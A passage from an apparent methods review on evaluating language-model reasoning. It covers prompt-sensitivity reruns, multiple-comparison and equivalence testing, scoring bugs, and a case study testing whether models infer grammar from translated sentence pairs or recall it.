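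| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Reworded, with headings | Python | Python, with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
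| Gemma 7B Instruct | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |

For five of the eight models, none of the four alternative prompts gave a significant change. But the researchers tried these prompts only on models that had already shown a significant drop. Some of those drops were probably large partly by chance, and such drops tend to shrink on any second test. Testing the other 12 models too would have shown whether some drops also grew. Llama 3 8B's small drops with the reworded prompts mean even less, because its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, which left little room for a large drop. Its score fell largely because it left many replies blank.

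Phi-2's score fell from 60.0% to 39.7% with the original prompt but rose from 63.0% to 66.6% when it wrote Python. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2 can set up the problems but makes mistakes in arithmetic. This is plausible, but the drop with the original prompt remained significant after they allowed for number size. Another possible explanation is that Phi-2 had memorized worked solutions to the original problems, which could have helped it in prose but not in Python. Phi-2 also left many questions blank with the original prompt but not with the others, which may account for part of the drop. To test for recall, the researchers could count how often Phi-2's wrong answers match the answer to the original problem.

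### One significant model or nineteen lower scores

Testing 20 models creates 20 chances of a false alarm. If the new names and numbers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value of 0.013, the second smallest, becomes 0.25. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop is significant.

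The corrected results are the ones to use for identifying which particular models got worse, and they support naming only Phi-2. Mirzadeh and colleagues made a claim about language models in general, so it also matters that 19 of 20 scores fell. If the scores were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, a result this lopsided would be extremely unlikely. But the scores are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If the numbers in those problems happened to be easy to work with, every model would do worse on the variants. A single analysis of all 20 models, with separate terms for models and problems, could have tested the general claim, but Długosz and colleagues fitted each model's results separately.

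The rerun therefore shows that the evidence against most of the individual models was weak, though the new names and numbers may still have affected their scores. Even a well-established drop would not prove a lack of reasoning, since the variants may be harder. The results are also weak evidence about today's systems, because the rerun covers only models from 2024 or earlier with at most 30 billion parameters.

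### Showing that a score did not move

A result that is not significant can mean that a change had no effect or that the test was too small to detect one. To show that a score stayed steady, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and test whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain larger than that. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin.

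*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested whether scores under different prompts were equivalent, using a margin of two points. The study gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past versions of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One experiment used three prompts: a plain question, detailed instructions casting the model as an expert LSAT instructor, and a request for only the letter of the answer. Ku compared each pair of prompts on the whole test and on each of its two sections, making nine comparisons per model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the equivalence test on all nine, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed none, although their scores did not change significantly either.

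Another experiment shuffled the answer options. The last column counts passes for the whole test and its two sections.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 3 of 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 0 of 3 |

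The small distilled model failed because 308 of its 1,037 questions switched. The standard error of a change in score is roughly the square root of the number of switches, divided by the number of questions, which here is √308 / 1,037, or 1.7 points. The model's 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 3.6, which is too wide for the margin. GPT-5 had only five switches, so its interval runs from a loss of about 0.5 to a gain of 0.3. If the distilled model switched at the same rate on a larger set, it would need about 6,400 questions to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the order made no difference.

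Small tests can also produce false alarms. On a newer LSAT with 77 questions, the other distilled model, based on Llama 8B, scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%. Correcting for the eight models tested would have raised the p-value to 0.08, and the difference on the smaller test would no longer have been significant.

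A two-point margin is large for a model that is nearly perfect. GPT-5 got about 12 of the 1,037 questions wrong, and a loss of two points would add 21 more errors. Its results varied much less than the margin allows, but another model this accurate could nearly triple its errors and still count as unchanged. For models near 100%, researchers could instead set the margin as a proportion of the errors.

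Reordering the options may have caused few of the small model's 308 switches. When Ku sampled five answers to each question without changing anything, this model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions. Researchers need this kind of repeat run to know how many answers would have changed anyway.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried to measure how much of a model's success or failure depends on the form of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the question. They made 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, extra spaces, added personas and paraphrases. They then divided the variance in correctness into two parts:

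total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The variance between items reflects difficulty, because some questions are harder than others in every version. The variance within items reflects how often the same question switches between right and wrong. Here is a small example with four questions in four versions, where 1 is a correct answer:

| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average | Variance within item |
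|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four averages have a variance of 0.125, and the variances within items also average 0.125. The prompt therefore accounts for half of the total variance, even though the model scores 50% on every version. This share measures how much results on individual questions vary between versions, rather than a loss of overall accuracy.

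Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares can be converted into the chance that two randomly chosen versions of an item get different verdicts, which is twice the average variance within items. That chance is about 25% for an open model with 50% accuracy and a share of one half, and about 9% for Claude Opus 4.5, with accuracy near 77% and a share of one quarter.

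The true shares could be lower, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and assumed that a repeat would give the same answer. That is reasonable for the open models, whose answers they read from the probabilities of the options. But GPT-5 and Claude wrote their answers, and GPT-5's can vary from run to run. If item B switched because of such variation, the method would still attribute the switch to the prompt. Guessing can also raise the share, because even a trivial edit may change a model's guess. This may be why the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models have become similarly good at these questions, which seems less likely for the smaller models.

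The average accuracy of the two frontier models changed as follows, in points:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words (typos, split words, extra spaces) | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | About 0 | About 0 |
| Added material, such as a persona or emotional phrase | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| Paraphrase | −0.1 | −5.0 |

*Brittlebench* concludes that frontier models are still brittle, while Ku found that changing the prompt hardly affected them. The two studies changed different things. Ku changed the instructions and the order of the options but not the text of the questions. The typo program in *Brittlebench* had a 50% chance of altering each word, and it could alter several letters in one word. "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each" might become "A bkaer filsl 4 trasy with 6 rlols each". A language model checked 2,400 questions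 with altered words and classified all but five as still answerable, but the typos may have made them harder to read. Paraphrasing barely lowered Claude's score, which fits Ku's results.

GPT-5 lost five points from paraphrasing when Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and asked for only the answer letter. In Ku's tests, it could reason at length before replying. That may explain why the results differ, though nobody has run both settings on the same paraphrases. Reasoning seems to help less with damaged text. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss from three of the most harmful word changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

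Romanou and colleagues also report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. As with the SQuAD rankings, this is less serious than it sounds because some models were nearly tied, with three of the six averaging between 46.9% and 48.7%.

### Edits that never reach the model

A software error can make a model look perfectly steady or extremely fragile. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) list the errors they found in their own tests of two 7-billion-parameter models on five safety benchmarks. The software for editing, prompting and scoring works the same way for reasoning benchmarks.

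One of the researchers' edits changed the labels of the answer options. The editing program stored the new label style in a field that the scoring program did not read, so the models received the original prompt every time on TruthfulQA and on BBQ, a test of social bias. The researchers had already fixed this error in another file, and a check of that file found that only 0.2% of the TruthfulQA prompts and 1.8% of the BBQ prompts were unchanged. The check missed the remaining error because the scoring program built its prompts elsewhere. In the results, an edit that never reaches the model looks the same as one that has no effect on it. The surest check is to save the exact text each model receives and compare it with the original.

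Fixing a scorer can introduce new errors. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, a rewritten scorer compared the probabilities of the words for the two verdicts. But it requested only the 50 most likely next tokens, which usually included neither word, and in those cases it gave the same default verdict regardless of the prompt. The measured effect of format and wording changes was exactly zero, which should raise suspicion because models nearly always change a few answers. Li and colleagues found the error only when they inspected the probabilities for individual items.

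Li and colleagues also failed to pair each original item with its variant when they calculated confidence intervals. Their early code randomly sampled original and edited items separately, so differences in difficulty did not cancel out. In Ku's data for GPT-5 with shuffled options, the standard error is about 0.2 points if each question is compared with itself and nearly 0.5 if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. After Li and colleagues fixed their code, the verdict changed for seven of their ten combinations of model and benchmark.

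### Answers that the scorer cannot read

In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, and a program searched the replies for an answer. The program found one in only 44% of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. A format change that made answers easier or harder for the program to find would therefore have changed the score, even if the model's choices stayed the same.

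*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how large this effect can be by testing five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The scorer took the first character of each reply as the answer, which worked when the models replied with a letter. When a prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, many replies began with a word such as "Looking" or "First", and the scorer marked them wrong.

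The researchers then scored the same replies in two better ways. One used a program to search each reply for a phrase such as "the correct answer is C". The other added "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and had the model choose a letter. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Average of four other prompts | Reasoning prompt, first character | Reasoning prompt, phrase search | Reasoning prompt, letter chosen at the end |
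|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

With the crude scorer, the reasoning prompt appeared to lower the models' scores by 65 points on average. With the phrase search, scores fell by four points, and with the added letter they rose by one. Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from how the researchers matched answers. The phrase search still failed on many of Qwen's replies because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the 256-token limit. Having the model choose a letter avoids this problem, but it also gives the model another chance to answer, so it measures something slightly different from the original reply.

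Scores below chance can reveal this kind of error. Guessing on ARC-Challenge would give about 25%, and all five models scored lower than that with the crude scorer. Karmakar and Chatterjee left the reasoning prompt out of their general comparison of prompt sensitivity for this reason, but a similar error may remain. They report that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, varied by 91.6 points across the other four prompts. Its lowest score was therefore at most 8.4%, while guessing would give about 50%. This model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the scorer may again have read the start of the reasoning instead of the answer.

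### A ratio that can reward the wrong model

Researchers sometimes combine several sensitivities into one number. Li and colleagues used a contrast selectivity ratio, which compares edits that change what the benchmark is testing with edits that change only the form:

ratio = *A* / max(*F*, *W*, 0.01)

*A* is the average size of the change in an item's score after an edit to the tested attribute, such as turning a harmless request into a harmful one. *F* and *W* are the same averages for changes of format and wording. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the scores changed more when the tested attribute changed than when the format or wording did. For Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA, *A* was 1.000, *F* was 0.120 and *W* was 0.105, so the ratio was 1.000 / 0.120 = 8.33.

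The ratio penalizes a model when the right response to an edit is no change. In BBQ, the edit swaps one demographic group for another. A perfectly fair model would treat both the same and get a ratio of zero. Mistral's ratio on BBQ was 0.038 / 0.113 = 0.34, and Qwen2.5-7B's was zero. These ratios alone don't show that the benchmark or the models failed. A model that ignores the question would also get zero, and Qwen scored 34% on BBQ's three-option questions, about what guessing would give, so its zero is weak evidence of fairness.

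A very small denominator can also inflate the ratio. Mistral's highest ratio, 84.86, came from XSTest, which checks that a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones that look similar. Format and wording changes hardly affected its score there (0.012 and 0.008). Li and colleagues therefore advise against reporting the ratio when both numbers are below 0.02.

The most serious problem is that the ratio uses changes in the score and not in the answer. When the baker's sale becomes more baking, a reasoner keeps its score by changing its answers, and a reciter loses its score by keeping them. If rewording affects neither model, their ratios are as follows:

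| Model | Change in score | Ratio from scores | Change in answers | Ratio from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Recites the old answer | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the ratio is calculated from scores, a model that recites answers gets the best result. Li and colleagues warn that the ratio does not check whether a change was in the right direction, and this seems to have affected their own results. Both models had an *A* of 1.000 on TruthfulQA, which means that all 200 items switched between right and wrong after every edit, although each model had started with only about half of them right. Models that understood the edited questions would have stayed right on many of them. But if the edits reversed the answer key and the models kept choosing the same options, every item would switch. Mistral's record ratio on XSTest has a similar explanation, because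 a model that almost never refuses requests would get the same results. Mistral was right on 56.5% of the original requests, and 99% of its answers switched between right and wrong when harmless requests became harmful and harmful ones became harmless.

Researchers can avoid the problem by recording the model's answers and calculating the ratio from how often they change. Edits that should not change the answer, like BBQ's swaps or the baker's blue trays, then belong in the denominator along with changes in format and wording.

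## A complete study: do models infer grammar from examples or recall it?

Linguists who document a little-known language can work out its grammar from sentences and their translations. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, tested whether language models can do this too. They combined several kinds of change described in the earlier sections. After each result, they looked for an alternative explanation and chose the next change to test it.

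Each prompt contains 16 to 1,024 pairs of sentences, followed by a multiple-choice question about grammar. Each pair consists of a sentence in a known language, usually English, and its translation into a language that the prompt does not name. The questions and answers come from Grambank, a database in which linguists have recorded 195 grammatical features across 2,467 languages. The main test uses 195 of those languages and 22 features that ordinary sentences can show, such as word order and plural endings. Grambank lacks a few of the answers, which leaves 4,084 items.

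Each question requires only a rule as its answer, whereas in olympiad puzzles like those of Majmudar and Filatova, a solver has to find a rule and then use it to translate, so a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Translation tests have the same problem. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a grammar book for Kalamang, a newly documented language of Indonesia. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct English translation, the model scored 34.4 with the whole book, 34.7 with only its translated examples and 27.5 with only its explanations. The examples helped, but they supply the meanings of words as well as evidence about grammar, so the model may have used them mainly as a dictionary.

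### Finding the word for "three" in Hausa

One item is a question about Hausa, a major language of West Africa: "What is the order of numeral and noun in the NP?" An NP is a noun phrase, such as "three months". Haynie explains in *What is the order of numeral and noun in the NP?* that the question covers numbers like "three" but not "third", and that some languages allow both orders. In one of the pairs, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three". The noun comes first in Hausa, and Dryer's *Hausa / Order of Numeral and Noun*, an entry in another database, gives the same order.

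Someone who knows no Hausa can't get the answer from that phrase alone, because either word could mean "three". Suppose two other pairs contain "three days" and "two months". The last column of this table shows the Hausa disguised with a made-up cipher.

| English | Hausa | In cipher |
|---|---|---|
| three months | *watanni uku* | *besello ama* |
| three days | *kwanaki uku* | *mbelemo ama* |
| two months | *watanni biyu* | *besello dora* |

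*Uku* appears in both phrases with "three" but not in the other one, so it must mean "three". It follows the noun. The same steps work for *ama*.

A model that reasons like this needs the translations. If researchers remove them, it can no longer tell which words are numbers. If they shuffle the Hausa sentences so that each is paired with the wrong English sentence, "three" and *uku* no longer occur together. Its accuracy should fall in both cases. Disguising the spelling or replacing English with another language the model reads well should do little harm. The model should also be able to answer questions about languages it has never seen.

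A model that recognizes Hausa and recalls its grammar should show nearly the opposite pattern. It doesn't need the translations, but it will struggle when the spelling is disguised or the language is unfamiliar.

### Removing and shuffling the translations

Zhang and colleagues tested two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The blind baseline is 60.5%, the score from always choosing the answer that is most common in Grambank. These are the open models' scores, in percent:

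| Material in the prompt | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the language, no sentences | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| 128 matched pairs | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| 128 sentences without translations | 80.3 | 79.0 |
| 128 shuffled pairs | 80.1 | 78.7 |

Removing or shuffling the translations changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and the same was true with 16, 32 and 64 pairs. Increasing the number of pairs from 16 to 128 added only 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% when given only the language's name, and adding sentences, however many, barely raised its score.

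With 1,024 pairs, shuffling seemed to matter more, lowering Gemma's score by 1.8 points and Qwen's by 2.9. But Qwen failed to answer 198 of the shuffled items, compared with 51 of the matched ones, mostly because it went through the sentences one by one until it reached its length limit. On the items it did answer, it scored 78.4% in both conditions.

The models were evidently not matching sentences with their translations, so the researchers tested whether they recognized the languages. They showed the models 16 sentence pairs and asked them to name the language. Gemma named 66% of the 195 languages correctly, Qwen 59% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. The open models also often named a language when they answered the grammar questions. For example, when Qwen was shown Estonian sentences and asked whether the language has postpositions (words like "ago" that follow the noun), it identified Estonian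 in its first sentence and then described how Estonian works.

The models may have recalled grammatical facts, but a model that can read Estonian could also find the postpositions in the sentences without looking at the English. This would explain why the models scored about six points higher with sentences than with the language's name alone. Removing the translations can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the models rely on what they already know about the language, so their scores do not show that they could work out the grammar of an unfamiliar one.

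The sentences helped Gemma even when it couldn't identify the language. The gain was 7.1 points for those languages, slightly more than the 5.3 points for languages it could identify. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text may still have revealed the language's family or region.

### Quoting evidence that does not match

The models quoted the pairs in their explanations, which made it look as if they were using them, but they quoted shuffled pairs just as often as matched ones. In a sample of 1,000 answers with 128 matched pairs, 79% of Gemma's answers, 86% of Qwen's and 92% of GPT-5.6 Luna's quoted at least one sentence. The prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to quote its evidence because its reasoning is hidden.

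In one shuffled item, Gemma correctly said whether Mískito, a language of Central America, marks plurals on nouns, but the evidence it gave was wrong. It said that "issues" was *niks munia*, words from a recipe that the shuffling had paired with an unrelated English sentence. With the correct pairs, Gemma translated "issues" as *aisan nani*.

Only 3.5% of Gemma's answers and 0.2% of GPT-5.6 Luna's mentioned that the pairs did not match, compared with 33% of Qwen's. Qwen's accuracy was the same as with matched pairs. A researcher who judged the models by their explanations would have credited them with an analysis that the shuffled text could not support.

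### Hiding the language with a cipher

The researchers next made the languages unrecognizable by using a cipher, as in LingOly-TOO, the olympiad benchmark with altered spelling. Their cipher replaced vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants.

The first cipher failed because it swapped letters only within each language's own alphabet. Of the languages written in Latin script, 87% have a unique set of letters beyond the basic English ones, so a text that contains *ą*, *ć*, *ę* and *ł* is Polish even if those letters are in the wrong places. Qwen still named between three and nine languages per run and gave the accents as its reason. The final cipher draws accented letters from a pool shared by all the languages.

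For the 127 languages that the researchers could encipher, enciphering cut Gemma's rate of correct identification from 64% to zero and Qwen's from 58% to less than 1%. GPT-5.6 Luna still recognized 3% to 4%, including Italian every time. Judging from the reported figures, Gemma's accuracy on the grammar questions with 128 pairs fell from about 79% to 64%, and Qwen's from about 77% to 63%.

Lost knowledge may explain only part of that 14-point drop. The cipher also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 8.1 points and Qwen's by 7.5 on the 15 languages, out of 127, that none of the models could identify even in their normal spelling. These drops were about half as large as those on the other languages. The models may have known something about the 15 languages without being able to name them, or the cipher may have made the text harder to process, since it increased the number of tokens by about 30%.

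Comparing two enciphered prompts avoids this problem, because enciphering lowers accuracy equally in both. With 128 enciphered pairs, removing the translations lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for Gemma and 3.5 for Qwen. Shuffling lowered it by 5.3 and 6.1 points, respectively. Increasing the number of enciphered pairs from 16 to 128 now raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Gemma and 2.3 for Qwen.

We would expect these changes in score from a model that infers grammar from the pairs. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped here, they could have concluded that models recall grammar when they recognize a language and infer it otherwise.

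### Replacing English with Japanese

But a model can depend on matched translations without inferring anything about the unnamed language. In the enciphered Hausa item, Qwen matched "three months" with the two disguised words in order, taking the first to mean "three" and the second "months". It then concluded that the number comes first, which is true of English but false of Hausa. This method needs a translation of the right sentence, so removing or shuffling the translations disrupts it. It also gives the correct answer whenever the unnamed language works like English, as it did in 62% of the items, so always giving the English answer would have scored only slightly less than either model did.

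To test for copying, the researchers kept the enciphered sentences the same and replaced the English ones with translations into 14 other languages, including Japanese, Turkish, Swahili and Welsh. A model that analyzes the unnamed language should give the same answers in every version, whereas one that copies should change its answers to fit the grammar of the known language.

The answers followed the known language's grammar. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence. When the prompt included Japanese translations, Gemma wrongly classified 74% of the languages without this word order as having it, compared with 15% when the prompt included no translations.

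The clearest evidence comes from items where the known and unnamed languages have different grammar, because copying and inference lead to different answers. Adding translations made Gemma 20 points more likely to give the known language's answer and Qwen 14 points more likely, averaged over the 15 known languages and allowing for how common each answer is worldwide. The translations did not make either model significantly more likely to give the correct answer for the unnamed language.

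Whether translations helped therefore depended on their language. English translations raised Gemma's overall accuracy by 4.8 points, while Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Turkish ones lowered both models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.6 points. Researchers would have reached opposite conclusions about whether translations help if they had tested only English or only Japanese.

Copying explains answers about word order much better than answers about word endings and similar markers. On word-order questions where the two languages differ, translations increased the share of Gemma's answers that matched the known language from 44% to 65%. On questions about endings and similar markers, the share rose only from 43% to 47%. The researchers ran this test only with 128 pairs, so it is unclear whether copying explains the improvement between 16 and 128 pairs.

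The wording of the prompt may have added to the effect. The prompt refers to "the grammar of a specific language" without saying that this is the unnamed language. Most readers would assume it is, as Qwen did in the Hausa item, but a model could have misread some questions as being about Japanese and answered them that way. Stating in the question which language is meant would rule this out.

Other research shows that models can make some use of material about a disguised language. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Rashid*, enciphered ten languages and gave GPT-5.1 word meanings, example translations and notes on grammar. This material improved its translations into English but hardly improved those into the disguised languages. Even with all of it, only 11.9% of the translations into English and 1% of those in the other direction scored above the worst possible mark. A model can translate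 into English by looking up the words and arranging them sensibly, so the improvement is weak evidence that it had learned any grammar. The notes also stated the main rules, which the models in Zhang and colleagues' study had to infer.

### Languages that no model could name

Another way to prevent recall is to choose languages the models don't know, which avoids the drawbacks of a cipher. Zhang and colleagues found 24 languages, out of 195, that none of the three models could reliably identify, including Burushaski, Nuer and Western Cham. For these languages, they asked the two open models about every feature in Grambank, making 3,775 items in normal spelling.

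Always choosing the most common answer would score 74.8%. Given only the language's name, Gemma scored 72.9% and Qwen 68.3%. Adding sentence pairs brought both close to 74.8%, but neither went above it with any number of pairs.

That baseline gets every unusual feature wrong, so the researchers looked separately at the 952 items where the most common answer was incorrect. If the models were learning from the sentences, their accuracy on these items should have risen. With 16 pairs, it fell from 41.0% to 36.7% for Gemma and from 46.6% to 35.5% for Qwen, and adding more pairs did not bring either model clearly above its starting point.

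Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fall back on patterns typical of the world's languages. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, found a similar preference when they asked models to rearrange English sentences according to the rules of invented languages. Models handled common word orders more easily than rare ones, even though a rare order, such as object first and subject last, is in principle no harder to produce. The prompts included the rules, so models had difficulty applying rules as well as finding them.

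However, many of Grambank's features may not show up in a small sample of sentences. One feature, for example, is whether a language has a regular way to turn a verb into a noun for the thing acted on. If the sample contains no example, a careful reader might reasonably answer "absent", which is also the most common answer for many features. Providing sentences could therefore lower even a good reasoner's accuracy on the unusual items, particularly since the prompt did not let the models say that the evidence was insufficient. Zhang and colleagues plan to have linguists mark which features can be determined from each sample.

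The 22 features in the main test are a fairer test of inference, because the researchers chose them for being visible in sentences. On the 15 unidentified languages written in Latin script, giving the most common answers would score 67.6%, while Gemma scored 69.5% and Qwen 70.1%. The margins over this baseline are six and eight items out of 318, which could easily be chance, so they do not show that the models could infer grammar. Even so, both models scored above the baseline here, which they failed to do on the full set of features.

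### What each change eliminated

Each experiment tests an explanation that the previous results left open, so the order matters. The results below are for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, with 128 pairs unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Prediction if the model infers grammar from the pairs | Result | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or shuffle the translations | Accuracy falls | Changes of at most 0.6 points with 16 to 128 pairs | The models get their answers by matching sentences with translations |
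| Encipher the unnamed language | Accuracy falls only as far as the text is harder to process | Drop of about 14 points, roughly half of it probably from lost knowledge | Knowledge of the language contributes nothing |
| Shuffle the enciphered pairs | Accuracy falls | Drop of 5.3 and 6.1 points | The models ignore the translations even when they can't recognize the language |
| Replace English with other known languages | Answers stay the same | Answers move toward the known language's grammar | The translations help mainly by revealing the unnamed language's grammar |
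| Use languages that no model can name | Accuracy beats the most common answers | No score above the 74.8% baseline with any number of pairs | The models can reliably find unusual features in unfamiliar languages, if the sentences show them |

Another study of the same problem shows that stopping earlier can change the conclusion. In *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026) also used Grambank, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They added three other models and covered 25 languages. The models could search sentences in which linguists had labeled each part of every word. All five did better with these examples than without them, and Yang and colleagues conclude that models can "induce non-trivial grammatical generalizations" from them.

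But their prompts named the language, so the examples may have helped the models use what they already knew, as the sentences seem to have done in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The labels also supply part of the analysis, since a model that sees a verb labelled as past tense does not have to infer that the language marks the past. Yang and colleagues suspect that background knowledge played a role, because the models did best in the areas of grammar where the most common answers were also right most often.

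### How far the result extends

The evidence for copying comes from two mid-sized open models, which the researchers ran on three samples of sentences. GPT-5.6 Luna is not a leading model either; Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes it as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5.6. The researchers ran it only once in each setting, on one sample, so small differences between its scores mean little.

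The open models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, although they still wrote out their steps. In a check on one sample of enciphered pairs, turning it on left Gemma's accuracy at 64.4% and changed Qwen's from 63.6% to 62.2%. A stronger model might benefit from it. Claude Opus 4.8's gold-medal score on new olympiad problems suggests that the best current models can infer a good deal of grammar, at least when experts have chosen examples that contain all the necessary evidence.

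The cipher results are limited to Latin script, because other scripts would be more likely to reveal the language. All the sentences are written and most are translations, while linguists in the field often work with recorded speech.

Finally, none of the changes altered the grammar of the unnamed language. Researchers could change the order in every Hausa phrase like *watanni uku* to *uku watanni*, keeping the spelling the same. A model that recalls Hausa would still answer that the noun comes first, while one that uses the sentences would answer that the number does. With English translations, a model that copies English word order would also put the number first, so it would look like it had used the sentences. Using Swahili as the known language would avoid this problem because Swahili puts the noun first, so recall and copying would both give that answer. Moving the number after the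 noun in languages that normally put it first would help identify a model that always answers that the number comes first.

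## What fragile and stable scores do and do not show

In the grammar study, Zhang and colleagues needed several changes to find out what a steady or falling score meant. A fall in the score after a change that should not matter does not prove that the model was not reasoning, and a steady score does not prove that it was.

### When a drop looks like recall

A drop in score on altered problems most strongly suggests that a model is recalling answers rather than reasoning when the altered problems are no harder than the originals and the model gives the originals' answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known logic puzzles and on altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the familiar puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. Most errors came from overcomplicating the problem or from "phantom recall", in which a model gives a remembered solution that no longer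 applies. Prompting for more structured thinking reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

Familiarity with a problem can affect a model's score even when the solution method stays the same. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models were almost perfect on the usual versions of famous probability problems, but significantly worse when the same probabilities were disguised in a new story. Many of these problems need only elementary mathematics. A model that solved them using the information in the prompt should have done about equally well on both versions, unless the new story was harder to follow.

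If such a drop is larger than chance would produce, it is good evidence that recognizing the original problems raised the model's score, but weaker evidence that the model cannot solve the altered ones. The rerun of GSM-Symbolic could establish a drop that large for only one model.

### An ability that does not show

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, which is how close a system's behavior comes to a standard of success, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of panic. They argue that researchers usually question whether a language model's success shows competence, but treat its failure as evidence that it lacks competence.

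A competent model can fail a test for several reasons. The test may demand a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. For example, researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better when researchers compare probabilities, because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgment about grammar. A model may also fail because it has too little room to compute, as when it must answer without writing out its steps.

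Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Some small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, learned a general method but still made mistakes on new problems because of memorized answers. Something similar could explain phantom recall. A model might be able to solve the altered puzzle but still give the old answer because its memory of the original was stronger. So even phantom recall, the strongest evidence of missing reasoning, doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or failed to use it.

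Arithmetic is another possible obstacle. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) separated setting up a problem from calculating the result. In the baker problem, the setup is writing 4 × 6 − 9, and the calculation is working out that it equals 15. On one- or two-step problems with no written working, models made more errors in the calculation than in the setup. These calculation errors make the score too low if the benchmark is meant to measure understanding of the situation, but they should count if it is meant to measure arithmetic reasoning as a whole.

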